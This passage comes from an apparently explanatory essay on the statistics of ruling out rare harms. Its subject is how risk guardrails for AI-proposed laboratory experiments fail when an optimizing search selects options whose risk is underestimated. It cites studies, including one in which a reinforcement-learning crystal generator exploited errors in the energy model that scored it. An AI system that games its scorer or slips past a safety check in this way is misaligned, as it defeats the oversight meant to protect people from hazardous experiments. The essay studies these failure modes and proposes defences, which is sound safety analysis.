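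### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm?

The amount of evidence that a harm estimate needs depends on how rare the harm must be. Suppose the investigators start with a uniform prior for the harm rate. After *n* trials without harm, the posterior probability that the true rate *p* exceeds some limit *x* is

$$\Pr(p > x \mid n \text{ clean trials}) = (1-x)^{n+1}$$

For a limit of 33% and three patients without a DLT, this is 0.67⁴, or 20%, which is below the usual 25% cap. Two patients would not be enough, because 0.67³ is 30%. A 25% cap requires being 75% sure that the rate is no higher than the limit. The table shows how many clean trials in a row that takes, and how many it takes to be 95% sure.

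| Limit on the harm rate | Clean trials to be 75% sure | Clean trials to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 13 | 28 |
| 1% | 137 | 298 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,385 | 2,994 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.4 million | about 3 million |

Establishing a limit of one in a thousand takes 2,994 trials with no harmful result. That is as many trials as there are usable patients in about 120 phase I trials of the average size in Iasonos and O'Quigley's review. A single harmful result would raise the total to about 4,700. The testing itself is also dangerous, because if the true rate is exactly one in a thousand, 2,994 trials have a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once. That risk may be acceptable if the harm is a broken flask, but not if it is an epidemic.

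With fewer trials, the result depends almost entirely on what people believed beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an experiment belongs to a dangerous type, which causes a disaster 1% of the time, and that otherwise it is harmless. Ten trials without a disaster lower the probability of the dangerous type only to 9.1%. By contrast, three patients without toxicity lowered the probability of the harsh curve from 33% to 24% in the three-curve example. **For rare and severe harms, whether a guardrail blocks an experiment therefore depends mainly on prior knowledge.** Dose-escalation designs are good at updating on past outcomes, but such updating contributes very little here.

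### A proposer that searches

Investigators choose the doses on a ladder before anyone fits the model to the trial's results. A capped trial does slightly favour the model's mistakes, because it tends to give the highest dose the model allows, and the model may underestimate that dose's risk. But it has only about five doses to choose from. An AI system that searches thousands of experiments for a good result can find many more such mistakes, even if it doesn't intend harm.

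Suppose a guardrail rejects any experiment with an estimated risk above 1%. Its estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, and a typical error is a factor of two in either direction. An experiment with a true risk of 10% gets through only if the estimate is at least ten times too low, which happens about once in 2,200 cases if the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one such experiment gets through is 0.2% when five are submitted and 99% when an AI system submits 10,000. Running the same estimator again would not help, because it would repeat the error.

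This effect can be large. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave an optimizer a learned model of which settings were permissible in simulations of two chemical plants and a water network. They added a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error at about 90% of randomly chosen settings. The optimizer's choices broke the true limits in 37% to 51% of cases without the margin, depending on the system, and in 35% to 49% with it.

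In a further test on the two plants, the margin covered as few as 17% of the settings that the optimizer chose. It covered a larger share of random settings equally close to the limit in almost every run, so closeness to the limit did not fully explain the low coverage. When the researchers used a penalty strong enough to move the optimizer away from the limit, the margin covered all its choices in 28 of 30 runs. Thind and colleagues also proved that even when a model has exactly the promised accuracy on random inputs, the share of the optimizer's choices that break the true limit can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

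Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a similar problem with estimates of benefit. They designed a simulation of placing refugees in cities in which no method could beat random assignment, yet standard methods estimated employment gains of around 60%. The error can persist even when the model is accurate on past data and researchers choose the policy on one dataset and evaluate it on another. One reason is that many models pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. A harm model that did this would underestimate the danger of experiments that nobody has tried.

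*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that learned to exploit errors in how its proposals were scored. The researchers rewarded an AI system for proposing new crystals that a fast energy model rated as stable. At one stage, the system found compositions for which the energy model gave absurdly good values. In another run, over half of its apparent successes were known elements packed in a new way. These passed the benchmark's novelty tests but were not new compounds. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that AI systems designing molecules may likewise produce ones that score well but are toxic or unstable.

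Prakash and colleagues added a guard after each exploit, and the share of proposals that were new, distinct and nearly stable rose from 13.4% in the original system to 45.5% in the final one. More exact calculations agreed with the energy model on 63 of the 67 structures checked. One guard gave no credit for stability when too few known materials were available for comparison. A harm guardrail could similarly withhold approval from any experiment unlike those in its records. But fixing each exploit after it appears is reasonable only when exploits are harmless, as they are in a simulation.

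An imperfect estimator doesn't always mislead a search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every option, which leaves the ranking correct, so searching harder does no damage. A guardrail with a fixed threshold would still approve some experiments it should reject, but the size of the error would be limited. The danger comes from errors that are largest for the options the search selects. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions simple or random behaviour is safe, while very competent pursuit of a flawed goal leads to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

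Another remedy is to test the estimator on the options that the search selects. Thind and colleagues approved a margin only if at most 19 of 300 such choices broke the true limit. When they checked 22 approved margins on new problems, the highest failure rate was 5%, below the target maximum of 12%. This method works well when a simulator can check the choices safely. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, however, would take about 3,000 checks without a failure, and a different optimizer would require new checks.

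### What an AI system might know beforehand

A phase I model usually describes a drug with one or two unknown numbers and a rough prior, whereas an AI system could draw on everything published about similar molecules, reactions and accidents. GPT-5 designed its first protein mixtures without any example data. Before the researchers gave it the best previous study, it also suggested several ingredients that had proved important in that study. This is good evidence that an AI system can bring useful prior knowledge of what works, but not that it knows what is dangerous.

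Knowledge of hazards may be weaker for AI-proposed experiments than for steps on a dose ladder. Gaulin's *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* describes a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which many leading models struggled to identify laboratory hazards and predict unsafe outcomes. Models have improved quickly, so these results may no longer apply to the best ones. But even a model that knew the literature very well would need experiments to establish the hazards. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that literature surveys and calculations are useful starting points but "no substitute for chemical hazard testing".

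Such testing can also make thousands of trials unnecessary, because it measures how harm arises instead of waiting for it. According to HSE, chemists first heat a few milligrams of a material to find the temperature at which it decomposes. They then use instruments that imitate plant conditions to measure how fast a runaway reaction would produce heat and gas. Chemists can learn more from a handful of these measurements than from hundreds of batches that happen not to explode. At a dye plant in New jersey, eight of 32 batches had temperature problems before an explosion injured nine people in 1998, a warning that anyone counting only explosions would have missed.

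Automated laboratories are well suited to running many small tests. GPT-5's laboratory ran four copies of each mixture in wells holding 20 microlitres, and at 160 mixtures a day it could in principle complete 2,994 tests in less than three weeks. These tests would establish a low harm rate only for experiments of the same kind and size. With the same volume of liquid, the mixture with the lowest cost per gram produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because the oxygen supply differed. If changing the container can alter the yield tenfold, a safe result in a small well is weak evidence about a production vessel, unless chemists understand what changes between the two.
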